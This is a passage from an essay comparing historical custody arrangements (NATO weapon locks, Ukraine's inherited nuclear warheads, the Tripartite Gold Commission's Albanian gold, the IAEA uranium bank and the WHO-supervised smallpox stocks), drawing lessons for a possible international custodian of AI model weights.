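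Kennedy had stopped further deployments for allied forces in 1961. In April 1962 he let them resume and ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to develop the locks as soon as practicable. His staff explained the decision to senior members of the committee on 1 May, according to *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962). On 6 June, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying locks for every current and future nuclear weapon with NATO commands. This included weapons for American as well as allied forces, so the locks would also guard against unauthorized use by American soldiers.

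Installing the locks took years. In June 1965 a presidential order still called for them at the earliest practicable date, starting with the weapons on alert. By then there were over 5,900 American nuclear weapons in Western Europe.

A coded lock delays a thief, and the length of the delay depends on its design. One early type used a four-digit code, which allows 10,000 combinations. Someone trying one every ten seconds would need about 28 hours to try them all. With six digits, the same search would take up to 116 days. Later locks also disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. But a thief with a workshop can try to bypass the lock or take the weapon apart, and the lock cannot protect the plutonium or uranium inside, which might be used in a new bomb. The guards therefore stayed at the bases. They had to delay a thief long enough to get help, and the lock had to prevent him from using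 the bomb before help arrived.

Locks also make weapons less ready for use. If an enemy destroys the radio links, the code may never arrive, leaving the weapon unusable. The American navy left its submarine missiles without such locks throughout the Cold War, mainly because a submerged submarine might not receive the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force later denied this. If Blair was right, the demand for readiness made these locks ineffective, just as it had undermined the Commission's custody.

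### Ukraine's inherited weapons

At the end of 1991 Ukraine had 176 long-range missiles in silos. Of these, 130 carried six warheads each and 46 carried ten, a total of 1,240. Several hundred more warheads were for cruise missiles on 44 bombers. This was the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, after those of Russia and the United States. Ukraine also had thousands of smaller battlefield weapons. President Leonid Kravchuk held up their shipment to Russia for some weeks in March 1992, but the transfer was complete by May.

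Moscow kept the launch codes and the command system. Under an agreement that the former Soviet republics signed in Minsk on 30 December 1991, the Russian president could decide to use nuclear weapons only with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, where the other Soviet long-range weapons were. This formally gave Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, a veto, but it is much less clear that he could have enforced it if Russia had sent a launch order directly to the missiles.

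In April 1992 Kravchuk placed the long-range forces in Ukraine under what both sides came to call administrative control. Ukraine paid, housed and promoted the officers, asked them to swear loyalty to it, and supplied and guarded the bases. It did not claim the right to launch the missiles. Russia objected, with some reason, that a state which commands the people around a weapon may in time gain control of the weapon itself. But Ukraine depended on Russia, because the plants that serviced and dismantled Soviet warheads were on Russian territory.

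The answers to the six questions look rather different in the three arrangements.

| Power | American bombs, early 1950 | Bombs on allied aircraft, with coded locks | Long-range warheads in Ukraine, 1992–93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possess | The Commission in law, mostly soldiers in practice | American custodians, at an ally's base | Ukrainian forces, though Russia disputed Ukraine's title |
| Block use | The Commission, unless the president overruled it | The United States by withholding the code, the ally by refusing to fly | Russia by withholding the codes, Ukraine by a veto on paper |
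| Use | The forces, after a handover | The ally, with the American code | Russia |
| Alter | The Commission | The United States | Russia, and perhaps Ukraine in time |
| Decide on release | The president | The American president | The Russian president, with Ukraine's agreement |
| Destroy | The Commission | The United States | Russia had the plants, Ukraine had the warheads |

### How long Ukraine would have needed

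Without the codes, Ukraine could not have fired the missiles in 1992. Specialists disagreed at the time about whether it could have taken them over later. Later accounts often say this would have taken twelve to eighteen months, while others thought that the bombers' cruise missiles would be quicker to convert, or that the whole task was beyond Ukraine's means. These were untested judgements by outsiders.

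Ukraine had some advantages. A factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built many Soviet missiles, including the ten-warhead type in Ukraine's silos, and engineers in Kharkiv had designed guidance systems. Ukrainian engineers could study the equipment for as long as they liked, with officers who had worked on it for years. Instead of obtaining Moscow's codes, they might have been able to replace the parts of the launch system that required them.

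However, Ukraine would have needed more than the ability to launch the missiles. They were built to reach the United States, so Ukraine would have needed new flight data for targets in Russia, some of which were probably too close to hit. It had no test site and no plants for making warheads or their nuclear material. It might have designed its own warheads using plutonium from the existing ones, but that would have meant starting a new weapons programme, though with a large supply of material. Russia would have been watching and might have attacked before Ukraine finished the work.

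So the dispute is partly about what operational control means. Getting one crude weapon to explode would have taken much less than maintaining, for decades, a force that could survive a Russian attack and strike back. Ukraine might have been able to explode a weapon fairly soon, but maintaining such a force would have required industries that it did not have and would have had to build in an economy where prices rose about a hundredfold in 1993.

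If one state stored a locked AI model and another held the key, there would be the same question of how long the first state would need to gain use of it. Without the key, the first state couldn't salvage anything from the encrypted weights as it could salvage plutonium from a warhead. But if it obtained the key, it would have little left to build before it could use the model.

### The agreements of 1992 and 1994

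On 23 May 1992 Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and the United States signed the Lisbon Protocol. It made the four former Soviet states parties to START, the Soviet-American treaty on reducing long-range weapons. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as states without nuclear weapons, as soon as possible. In a separate letter Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, promised to remove all nuclear weapons from the country within the seven years that START allowed for reductions.

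The Ukrainian parliament was less willing, and in July 1993 it declared that Ukraine owned the weapons on its territory. In November it ratified START with conditions. Ukraine would eliminate only part of the arsenal for the time being, and it did not consider itself bound by its promise in Lisbon to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The parliament wanted compensation for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of dismantling the missiles, and protection from Russia.

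Kravchuk reached an agreement with Russia and the United States in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia for dismantling, at least 200 of them within ten months. In the same period Russia would deliver reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for Ukraine's power stations. The United States would advance Russia $60 million and give Ukraine at least $175 million towards dismantling. Ukraine and Russia would exchange warheads for fuel in stages, so neither had to deliver everything first, a requirement that had helped to defeat the 1946 plans.

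Security was harder to exchange in this way. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in accordance with the UN Charter. They also promised to ask the UN Security Council to help if someone attacked Ukraine or threatened it with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about the commitments, but they did not promise to fight for Ukraine. American negotiators deliberately spoke of "assurances" instead of "guarantees", the word the United States used for its allies. Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty the same day, and the last warheads left for Russia by 1 June 1996.

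### Opposing readings of Ukraine's position

Some people say that Ukraine never really had nuclear weapons, only Russian weapons on its territory, since Russia had the codes, serviced the warheads and had taken over the Soviet Union's role as a nuclear power. In their view, Ukraine gave up nothing it could have used. Russian officials preferred this account, and many Western arms-control specialists also stress that Ukraine had no operational control.

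Others say that Ukraine gave up a deterrent that might have prevented the Russian invasions of 2014 and 2022. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993, in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, that Ukraine could not defend itself against Russia with conventional forces and that no state would give it a meaningful security guarantee. His prediction about the guarantee now looks correct. In a reply published alongside it, Steven Miller warned that a Ukrainian nuclear force would be vulnerable and might provoke the Russian attack it was meant to deter.

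Mariana Budjeryn's *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) gives more weight to Ukraine's legal argument. Ukraine was as much a successor to the Soviet Union as Russia was, so it claimed a share of Soviet property, including the warheads. It could claim to own the warheads without claiming a right to use them, and it asked for compensation and security in return for giving them up.

This reading seems closest to what happened. Ukraine had physical possession of the warheads and some chance of gaining control of them later, and it traded both away. The first reading is right about the codes but does not explain why the United States and Russia spent more than two years bargaining with a country that supposedly had nothing to give. They did so because the warheads were in Ukraine and the locks might not hold forever. The second reading treats the arsenal as a deterrent that was ready to use, but Ukraine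 would have had to build much of that deterrent under the threat of sanctions and possibly war.

Ukraine had traded away all its warheads by 1996, so it had none to withhold when Russia later broke its promises. A state that handed over an AI model could secretly keep a copy, which would protect it if the other parties broke their promises. The other parties would know this and would probably offer less in return for the model.

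## Looted gold and reactor fuel: two stores whose holders did not use them

Civilian custody of American nuclear weapons eroded because the armed forces wanted them ready for use. Gold and reactor fuel are easier to leave unused because they can be stored for decades and nobody needs to practise with them. Two international stores of these materials are perhaps the closest precedents for custody without control. From 1946 to 1998, the United States, the United Kingdom and France held gold that Nazi Germany had looted, and jointly decided when each owner received its share. Since 2019, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has kept uranium for reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, under a release rule that its governing board approved in advance. Neither the three governments nor the IAEA used what they held, but the governments withheld Albania's gold until 1996, and two of them released it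 only in exchange for payment of unrelated debts.

### The gold pool

During the Second World War Germany took gold from the central banks of the countries it occupied. In January 1946 the Allies agreed in Paris to pool the monetary gold (gold that a country holds as part of its financial reserves) they found in Germany. The UK Foreign Office's *Looted Gold* (1951) reproduces the terms. A country had to establish that Germany had looted a definite amount of its monetary gold, or had wrongfully removed it after 12 March 1938, the day German troops entered Austria. It would then get a share in proportion to its loss, and accept that share as full settlement of its claims on Germany for the gold.

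The three governments set up the Tripartite Gold Commission on 27 September 1946 to judge the claims and work out the shares. Each government appointed one commissioner, and their decisions had to be unanimous. Only governments could make claims. The Commission sat in Brussels. By 1997, according to the State Department's *Tripartite Gold Commission (TGC)* (1997), its commissioners were the three countries' economic counsellors there, and its only employee was a secretary general who worked in rented space at the British chancery.

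The Commission could look after hundreds of tonnes of gold with so few people because others guarded it. According to the American government's 1997 report *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets*, much of the gold started in an American depository in Frankfurt, and over the years the Commission kept it in accounts with the New York branch of the American central bank, the Bank of England and the French central bank. The British, French and American governments therefore all had gold on their own territory that belonged to other states.

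The Commission divided the gold in proportion to valid claims. The three governments' closing statement, the State Department's *Dissolution of the Tripartite Gold Commission* (1998), put the pool at 336.4 tonnes and the valid claims at 514.1 tonnes. That is enough to meet about 65 per cent of each claim, although the statement gives about 64. The Commission's running costs over fifty-two years took 1.4 tonnes, or 0.4 per cent, of the pool.

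The commissioners had little to decide once they had accepted a country's evidence. In October 1947 they announced a first distribution of about 128 tonnes of gold to Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, whose claims raised no legal problems. The Allies were still negotiating with neutral countries for more gold at the time. Most of the pool went back to its owners in the 1940s and 1950s. For these claimants the Commission worked much like an escrow agent, and the three governments that ran it do not seem to have gained anything from holding the gold.

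### Three claims to one store of gold

In 1943 German forces removed 2,338.7565 kilograms of gold from Rome. It came from the National Bank of Albania, in which the Italian government held most of the shares. In January 1945 Albania's new communist-led government confiscated the bank's assets without compensation. Albania and Italy both then claimed the gold from the pool. The Commission made a provisional decision, revoked it, and concluded that it lacked the authority to settle the matter. In April 1951 the three governments agreed to accept the opinion of an independent jurist, to be chosen by the president of the International Court of Justice.

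By then Britain wanted the gold too. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, off the Albanian coast, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible and in 1949 awarded Britain £843,947, but Albania had offered only a token sum.

In a statement published with their agreement, the three governments said that if the arbitrator decided the gold was Albania's, they would deliver it to Britain in partial payment of the award, unless Albania or Italy applied to the International Court within 90 days. Britain, one of the three holders, would therefore receive Albania's gold if neither country applied. Clients would soon leave an escrow agent who named himself as a creditor in the release rule, but the claimants to the gold had no other holder to turn to.

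The arbitrator found for Albania on 20 February 1953. Albania did not apply to the Court, but Italy did on 19 May, two days before the deadline. Italy asked to receive the gold as compensation for the 1945 confiscation, and asked that its claim take priority over the British one.

### The Monetary Gold judgment

Italy then questioned whether the International Court of Justice could hear the case Italy itself had brought, because Albania had not consented to the Court's jurisdiction. In *Case of the Monetary Gold Removed from Rome in 1943* (1954), the Court called this "unusual" for an applicant but unanimously accepted the objection.

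Italy could have the gold only if Albania owed it compensation, and Albania owed compensation only if its 1945 law had broken international law. Ruling on that law would have meant deciding a dispute between Italy and Albania in Albania's absence. Albania's legal interests would have formed "the very subject-matter of the decision". Britain argued that Albania's consent was unnecessary because the only issue was whether Britain or Italy should receive the gold. The judges disagreed because they could not choose between the two without first deciding what Albania owed Italy. For the same reason, they declined by thirteen votes to one to rank the Italian claim against the British one. Australia later used the judges' reasoning to try to stop Nauru's lawsuit, but failed.

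Britain had also argued that Italy's objection amounted to withdrawing its application. If the Court had agreed, Britain could have claimed the gold under the 90-day rule. The Court held that the application was still valid.

The arbitrator had found that the gold had belonged to Albania in 1943, Italy had applied to the Court in time to stop the automatic transfer to Britain, and the Court could not say who should get the gold. The three governments had agreed what to do if nobody went to court, and had promised to obey whatever the Court decided, but they had made no plan for the Court being unable to decide, so the gold stayed at the Bank of England.

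Albania signed the Paris agreement in order to share in the pool, and the Allies could easily have closed the gap then by requiring every participant to accept a tribunal for disputes. A custodian of AI models could require all its members to accept a court's jurisdiction before anyone deposits a model, because once a dispute begins, the state that expects to lose has little reason to agree.

### How custody became leverage

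After the judgment, Britain and Italy looked for a compromise. History Commons' *UK Government's Claim to Albanian Monetary Gold* (1955), a description of a Foreign Office file, mentions concern about how the British public would react if the government gave up its claim to all the gold. According to History Commons, another file records that Britain was willing to divide the gold, but France would not agree to a distribution because Italy had not legally established its claim. France had no claim to the gold, but as one of three holders it could stop a settlement.

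British ministers gave different accounts of who held the gold. According to Hansard (1981), the official record of debates, one told Parliament in April 1981 that the gold was in the Commission's custody and that Britain could not decide alone what happened to it. That October the foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, said that the government held no Albanian gold and that the Bank of England held it to the Commission's account. Ten years later another minister told the House of Lords, "we have the gold", according to Hansard. This did not contradict Carrington, who was referring to legal authority over the gold rather than its location.

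In 1990 William Waldegrave, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that Britain would agree to release the gold only when Albania had paid the Corfu Channel award (Hansard 1990). He also said that the survivors and the families of the dead had long since received compensation under the regulations of the time. The delay therefore served to recover money for the British state rather than for the victims.

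The United States had its own grievance against Albania, which had nationalised American property after the war. According to a declassified State Department cable, an Albanian official later told the American ambassador that in 1984 Washington had refused to discuss returning the gold unless Albania first agreed to pay about $2 million in claims for that property.

Albania's communist government fell in the early 1990s, and the new one wanted to settle. The State Department's *British and Albanians Agree on Gold and Claims Settlement* (1992), another embassy cable, describes how the two sides agreed on a sum. The British negotiator said he would name a figure and would not haggle, then named $2 million. His Albanian counterpart accepted immediately. The British had the impression that he had instructions to accept whatever they proposed, although Albania had informally suggested the same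 sum a year earlier. In pounds, the settlement was somewhat more than the original award, but it was worth far less after forty years of inflation.

In return, Britain agreed on 8 May 1992 to let Albania have about 1,574 kilograms of gold, roughly two-thirds of what the Germans had taken, since every claimant got only a share. Albania's payment to Britain was to be "closely linked" to the delivery of the gold. But the delivery also needed American and French consent, so Britain had to wait for its money until both countries were satisfied. In January 1993 British officials were hoping for an early American agreement with Albania, according to the State Department's *Albanian Gold and U.S. Claims* (1993).

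That agreement took until March 1995. Under the Justice Department's *U.S.-Albanian Claims Settlement Agreement* (1995), Albania promised $2 million for the American claims, payable at the moment the gold was released. An earlier draft had put the claims at $1.5 million. France was the last to approve, The Independent reported. On 29 October 1996 the Commission's secretary general met Albanian representatives in London to complete the transfer, and Albania settled the British claim at the same time, according to Hansard (1996).

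Albania had paid $4 million to recover its own gold. At that month's market price of about $380 an ounce, 1,574 kilograms was worth about $19 million, or £12 million, so The Independent's figure of £6.5 million seems too low.

The British position had some merit. Albania had ignored a judgment of the International Court for over forty years, and in most countries a creditor who wins in court can have the debtor's assets seized. The American claims were weaker, because no international court had ruled on them. In both cases, though, the holders were meant to return the gold and instead used it to settle disputes that had nothing to do with the German looting. Czechoslovakia also waited a long time for a payment, which it received only in 1982, after agreeing to compensate British and American owners of nationalised property.

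The Commission could be used to collect debts, though nobody had designed it for that, because its decisions required unanimity, it had no deadline, and delay cost the three governments almost nothing. The Commission's expenses came out of the pool, so the claimants paid for the delay. A state that needs the consent of several governments can face a separate demand from each. A treaty for a model could forbid members to link its release to any other dispute, and exclude a member from the vote if the applicant owed it money. The ban on linking would be hard to enforce against a member that kept finding reasons to postpone its decision. Automatic release to the owner after a deadline would probably be more effective, but few states would accept that for a dangerous model.

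### A bank for reactor fuel

The IAEA's uranium bank has a much narrower release rule and is meant to keep a state from running out of fuel because of a political dispute. Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium, which contains about 3 to 5 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, compared with 0.7 per cent in natural uranium. Bombs usually need around 90 per cent. An enrichment plant can make both, so governments worried about the spread of nuclear weapons want few such plants. But a state without one depends on foreign suppliers and may build its own in case they cut it off.

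The bank is insurance against that. It holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in sixty steel cylinders, enough to make fuel that would power a large city for three years, according to the IAEA. A senior American official described the bank as "not the first place you go to for nuclear fuel" in World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank*.

Donors paid for the fuel store, so the likely users of the fuel, unlike the owners of the looted gold, did not have to pay for storage. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation backed by the investor Warren Buffett, pledged $50 million in 2006 on the condition that states gave another $100 million and the IAEA's Board of Governors approved the plan. The United States, the European Union, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Norway and Kazakhstan contributed. AsiaNews (2015) reported that Kuwait and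 the Emirates gave $10 million each and Norway $5 million. The money was to cover the first ten years of operation.

### What Kazakhstan agreed to

A host-state agreement is a treaty in which a country accepts an international body's property and staff on its territory and agrees which of its laws will not apply to them. Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed theirs on 27 August 2015, and it came into force on 31 January 2017. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016) separates ownership from guarding in some detail.

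The IAEA owns the uranium and legally controls it. The cylinders are at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan, where the licensed Kazakh operator stores, weighs and moves them. Kazakhstan pays for the storage, including electricity, heating and staff, and charges the agency one euro a year. The agency pays for the uranium, the transport and its own monitoring equipment. If Kazakhstan broke the agreement and the bank had to leave the country, Kazakhstan would pay for the move.

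Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate the fuel, whether by court order, decree or new legislation. Its officials need the consent of the IAEA's Director General to enter the store, except for official safety and security inspections, the operator's agreed duties, and emergencies. The operator must record and report every such visit. The agency may add its own locks and seals, and its staff have permanent access, though Kazakhstan may send someone with them.

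These exceptions are reasonable for steel cylinders that each hold about a tonne and a half of uranium, because an official who enters during a fire cannot carry one out. But he could copy a model's weights and leave with them, and the log would record only that he had been in the building. A host-state agreement for a model would need either to keep the host's inspectors away from readable weights or to let them inspect only the building around an encrypted copy.

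The agreement also forbids Kazakhstan from obstructing the movement of the fuel. The IAEA has to send a list of what it wants to import or export at least 90 days ahead, and details of the transport at least 30 days ahead. A power station that refuels every year or two can usually plan around this, but hospitals under a cyberattack could not wait that long for help from a stored model.

Kazakhstan is landlocked, so a shipment must also cross a neighbour's territory. In 2015 the Board approved a transit agreement with Russia, World Nuclear News reported in *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements*. If Russia refused to honour it, the agency would have to find another route. Neither Kazakhstan nor Russia has any formal say over who receives the fuel, but either could delay a delivery.

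The treaty does not prevent Kazakhstan from seizing the store by force, and the guards are Kazakh, but the country would gain little by doing so. It is the world's largest producer of natural uranium, it has no enrichment plant that could take the fuel further towards a bomb, and the theft would be obvious at once. The arrangement works partly because the host does not particularly want what it is guarding, whereas any state capable of protecting a dangerous AI model might want to have it.

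### Who can buy the fuel, and who decides

A state that wants fuel from the bank has to meet conditions that the Board of Governors approved in advance:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of low-enriched uranium to one of its power stations.
- It cannot get the fuel on the market, from another state or in any other way.
- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which opens all its nuclear material to inspection, and is complying with it.

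According to the IAEA, the Director General decides whether a request meets the conditions and keeps the Board informed. The Board's thirty-five governments therefore do not vote on each sale. Under the gold pool's rule, by contrast, any one of three governments could refuse a payment for reasons of its own.

The Director General still has to judge what counts as exceptional and whether a state has really tried every other source. Compliance is the more political condition, because the Board can find a state in breach of its safeguards agreement, as it did with Iran in 2005. A state found in breach is among the most likely to lose its ordinary suppliers, but the bank could not supply it. India, Israel and Pakistan do not qualify either, because they have no comprehensive safeguards agreements.

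Nobody yet knows how well the rule works under pressure. In July 2025 the IAEA still listed the full 90 tonnes, so it had apparently released none in nearly six years of operation. That is not a failure, since there may have been no country that needed the fuel. But the first request could come from a country that a powerful member wants to punish, and it would not be clear until then whether the Director General could approve it.

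### The fear of a new dependence

Several developing countries distrusted the idea of fuel banks because they expected the states with enrichment plants to offer guaranteed fuel and then argue that nobody else needed a plant. A country that accepted this would depend permanently on foreign fuel, with only a small reserve to draw on.

In 2009 the Board approved a similar reserve that Russia offered to keep at Angarsk in Siberia, with eight members voting against and three abstaining. In December 2010 it authorised the IAEA's own bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions and Pakistan absent, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*. Opponents of the Russian reserve may have preferred an international owner. However, the Board's membership changes every year, so the eight governments did not necessarily change their minds.

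The IAEA replied that the bank does not affect any state's right to develop its own fuel facilities and must not distort the market. This is legally correct, because a buyer does not have to promise to do without an enrichment plant. But the objectors were right about the motive, at least the American one. The State Department's *International Atomic Energy Agency Approves Agreement to Establish Nuclear Fuel Bank* (2015) welcomed the bank partly because it would reduce "incentives for the spread of sensitive technologies to new countries".

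The bank probably makes its users a little less dependent, because it gives them a second source if a supplier cuts them off. Russia also keeps a guaranteed reserve, the United Kingdom guarantees enrichment services, and the United States has a national stock. Having several sources limits what any one holder can demand, whereas Albania could get its gold only from the Commission. A custodian that offered states occasional use of a dangerous model, so that they didn't have to build their own, would meet the same suspicion. If no comparable model existed elsewhere, its members would have much more to bargain with.

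### The six questions

The answers for the gold describe Albania's share between 1954 and 1996.

| Power | Albania's gold | The uranium bank |
|---|---|---|
| Possess | The Bank of England, for the Commission | A Kazakh plant, for the IAEA |
| Block use | Each of the three governments | The Director General under the conditions, and the host or a transit state by breaking its agreement |
| Use | None of the holders had the right to | A buyer, after delivery |
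| Alter | Nobody had a reason to | The IAEA may sample and blend it, but nobody in Kazakhstan can enrich it further |
| Decide on release | The three governments unanimously | The Director General, applying the Board's conditions |
| Destroy | Nobody had the right to | The IAEA as owner, though it has no reason to |

Neither holder needed to use what it held. The three governments had gold reserves of their own, and the IAEA has no power stations. The difference, shown in the fifth row, is that the three governments could add conditions whenever they liked, while the Director General must apply conditions that others wrote before any buyer appeared. The uranium bank has the better design, but the gold pool has been through far more disputes.

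### What depends on the gold and the uranium themselves

Gold and reactor fuel can be stored for decades and still be useful, which may not be true of a model. Gold does not decay, and uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. The IAEA says it has to recertify its uranium cylinders regularly to keep them fit for transport, but fuel from 2019 will still run a reactor in 2040. Albania lost the use of its gold for decades, but the gold kept its value. Its share was worth about $1.8 million at the official gold price of 1954 and ten times that in 1996. Model weights do not decay either, but newer models can make them obsolete within a few years, so a member that delayed release that long would in effect have refused it for good.

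Gold and uranium are also easy to count. The 1951 agreement gives the weight of the gold from Rome to a tenth of a gram. An inspector can check sixty cylinders in a day, and a missing one leaves a visible gap on the floor. When the Commission paid Albania, the gold left the vault, and nobody had to wonder whether Britain still had the same bars. If a custodian returned a model, the owner could never be sure that the custodian had not kept a copy.

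Because pure gold is interchangeable, the Commission could give each claimant about 65 per cent of its loss without tracing particular bars. This also made it easier for gold that did not belong in the pool to be distributed. In 1947 the Commission announced that it was not responsible for gold taken from people in the death camps, which was meant to help refugees. But the German central bank had mixed some of that gold into its reserves, and the United States later transferred it to the pool (State Department 1998). The three governments eventually urged the claimants to give up much of their final shares for a fund. A model's fingerprint would make this kind of confusion unlikely, but a model file cannot be divided into useful fractions. Several claimants can share time on it only if somebody runs it.

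The most important difference is how much harm a release could do. Nobody feared that Albania would use its gold to hurt anyone. The IAEA's uranium can fuel a power station but would need much more enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, and the agency sells it only to states whose nuclear material it inspects. If it sold to a state that wanted a bomb, its inspectors would still have a chance to notice before the state had built one. A state that received the weights of a dangerous model could copy them and use them in an attack the same day, so the model's custodian would need a far stricter release rule than the uranium bank's.

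## The smallpox virus: two laboratories under international supervision

Counting vials of a virus proves much less than counting gold bars or cylinders of uranium, because a laboratory with one live sample can grow more. Since 1983, all declared stocks of variola virus, which causes smallpox, have been in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, later Russia. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, supervises both laboratories but has no virus of its own. The laboratories also do the research on the virus they store, and their governments have repeatedly argued for delaying its destruction.

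### How the stocks came to be in two places

*6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab* (Asher, 2026) reports that smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. A vaccination campaign led by the WHO ended its natural spread in 1977. About 75 laboratories had reported stocks of the virus in the mid-1970s, and the WHO asked them to destroy their samples or send them to a few secure sites. Most had little use for the virus once the disease was disappearing. Other laboratories had another reason to comply after 1978, when the virus infected and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England.

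By 1981 only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and South Africa still had declared stocks. Britain sent its collection to the United States, and South Africa destroyed its own in 1983. That left the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow as the only declared holders. In 1994 Russia moved the Moscow collection to VECTOR, a state research centre near Novosibirsk.

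The WHO had no power to search laboratories that said they had no virus left, and it could not see what the Soviet Union did with the virus elsewhere. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the programme had produced smallpox virus by the tonne and that VECTOR had worked on it. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that there had been a biological weapons programme, but Russia has not confirmed Alibek's account of the smallpox work. If Alibek was right, one of the two official custodians was making weapons from the virus while other states relied on it to keep the virus safe.

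### Who approves research

Each laboratory holds and guards its own collection. A WHO advisory committee, set up in 1999 with members from every region, assesses proposals for research on the live virus, and WHO staff approve them. In 2018 the staff approved ten continuing projects, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). Only the two laboratories may work with the live virus, and other laboratories may hold no more than 20 per cent of its DNA. Nobody may genetically engineer the virus or try to produce it from DNA.

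These rules are recommendations, which the WHO expects states to write into their own laws. If the WHO refuses a request, the laboratory is supposed to drop the project, but the WHO cannot physically block the laboratory's access to the virus.

The laboratories apparently complied with one refusal by the WHO. Walgate reported in *Gene manipulation for variola?* that in 2004 the committee voted to let American and Russian researchers insert a marker gene into the virus to speed up drug screening. Campaigners and some member states protested, and the WHO's Director-General reversed the decision. There is no public sign that either laboratory went ahead. Both probably valued the WHO's approval more than this experiment, so the case does not show what would happen if a government badly wanted the result.

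### What the inspectors see

The WHO is supposed to send a team of independent experts to each laboratory every two years. WHO (2018) described a five-day visit to the CDC in May 2017. The team spent one day inspecting the high-containment laboratory, its machinery, the long-term store and an isolation hospital. Two inspectors could enter the store. Two people from the Russian laboratory came as observers, but they had to leave when the team discussed its findings in private.

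The inspectors came during the annual shutdown, after the CDC had decontaminated the laboratory. This let them into areas that are hard to reach when staff are handling the virus, but they saw nobody at work and watched an archived video of one transfer of material instead. They found nothing that needed immediate correction, though trainers had not consistently signed the staff's training records. The WHO asked for an action plan within 30 days and said that responsibility for safe storage remained with the CDC.

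An inspection like this can show fairly well whether a laboratory is careful, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody has grown an extra vial since the last visit. The CDC's electronic inventory records every change, and American regulators check it each year, but a government that wanted an undeclared sample could leave it out of the inventory.

The WHO also depends on the laboratories to let it in and to report what happens between visits. When a CDC freezer failed in April 2021, staff moved the samples and informed the WHO in writing, according to *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus smallpox collection*, a repost of material from the advisory committee. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no inspection of VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. A gas explosion there injured a worker in September 2019, and Russian officials said no dangerous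 material was in the room. The pandemic probably explains much of the gap in inspections, although inspectors reached the CDC in Atlanta in May 2022.

The United States gave a year's notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO. Inspectors still visited the CDC in April 2026, after the notice had expired, and WHO (2026) again reported nothing that required immediate correction. The visit is encouraging, but supervision of the larger collection now depends mostly on American goodwill.

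### Four decades of postponement

The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's member states, first discussed destroying the stocks in 1986. The WHO planned to destroy them in 1993 but postponed this under pressure from the United States and other developed countries, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*. The Assembly then set June 1999 as the new date. A month before that date, it authorised "temporary retention" until 2002 at the latest, according to the WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001).

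In 2002, months after someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, the World Health Assembly extended the temporary retention of the virus again, this time without a deadline. Its resolution, *Smallpox eradication* (2002), postponed setting a new date until states could agree on one.

In 2011 the United States and Russia wanted the World Health Assembly to wait until 2016 before setting a date for destroying their smallpox virus stocks. Iran led the opposition, and the Assembly settled on another discussion in 2014, according to MyJoyOnline's *Smallpox decision deferred again*. It also reaffirmed that the stocks should eventually be destroyed. Discussions in 2014, 2016 and 2019 did not produce a date.

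WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* states that the 2024 Assembly endorsed keeping the virus for research, with another review in 2029 or sooner. WHO's progress report for the next Assembly is more cautiously worded, recording that member states noted the benefits of the research and said it should continue.

### Whether to destroy the virus

The case for destruction starts with the risk of an accident or theft. Few people under fifty have had a smallpox vaccination, so an escape today could do far more damage than the one in Birmingham. Vaccine makers do not need variola, because smallpox vaccines contain vaccinia, a related and much milder virus. Scientists already have complete variola genome sequences. Asher cites a 2010 review for the WHO that found no essential public health purpose for the stocks.

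Campaigners also object that researchers keep finding reasons to continue. In its 2012 *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* to the WHO's board, People's Health Movement complained that the number of projects was growing even though a major review had concluded that the programme was nearly finished.

The best argument for keeping the virus is that it can help in testing new drugs. Nobody has smallpox, so doctors cannot test a drug on patients, and regulators rely on animal tests with related viruses and laboratory tests that can include the smallpox virus itself. In 2018 most members of the advisory committee thought that new vaccines needed no work with live virus beyond the studies already approved. Members disagreed about diagnostic tests, but a majority thought that drug development still required live virus. They particularly wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat,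 which the United States had just approved.

The United States approved such a drug, brincidofovir, in 2021. The committee still recommended developing more drugs at its meeting in November 2024. It noted that the virus behind mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, had become resistant to tecovirimat in a few patients who needed long treatment. This medical concern is reasonable, and brincidofovir has serious side effects, but there will always be a reason to develop another drug.

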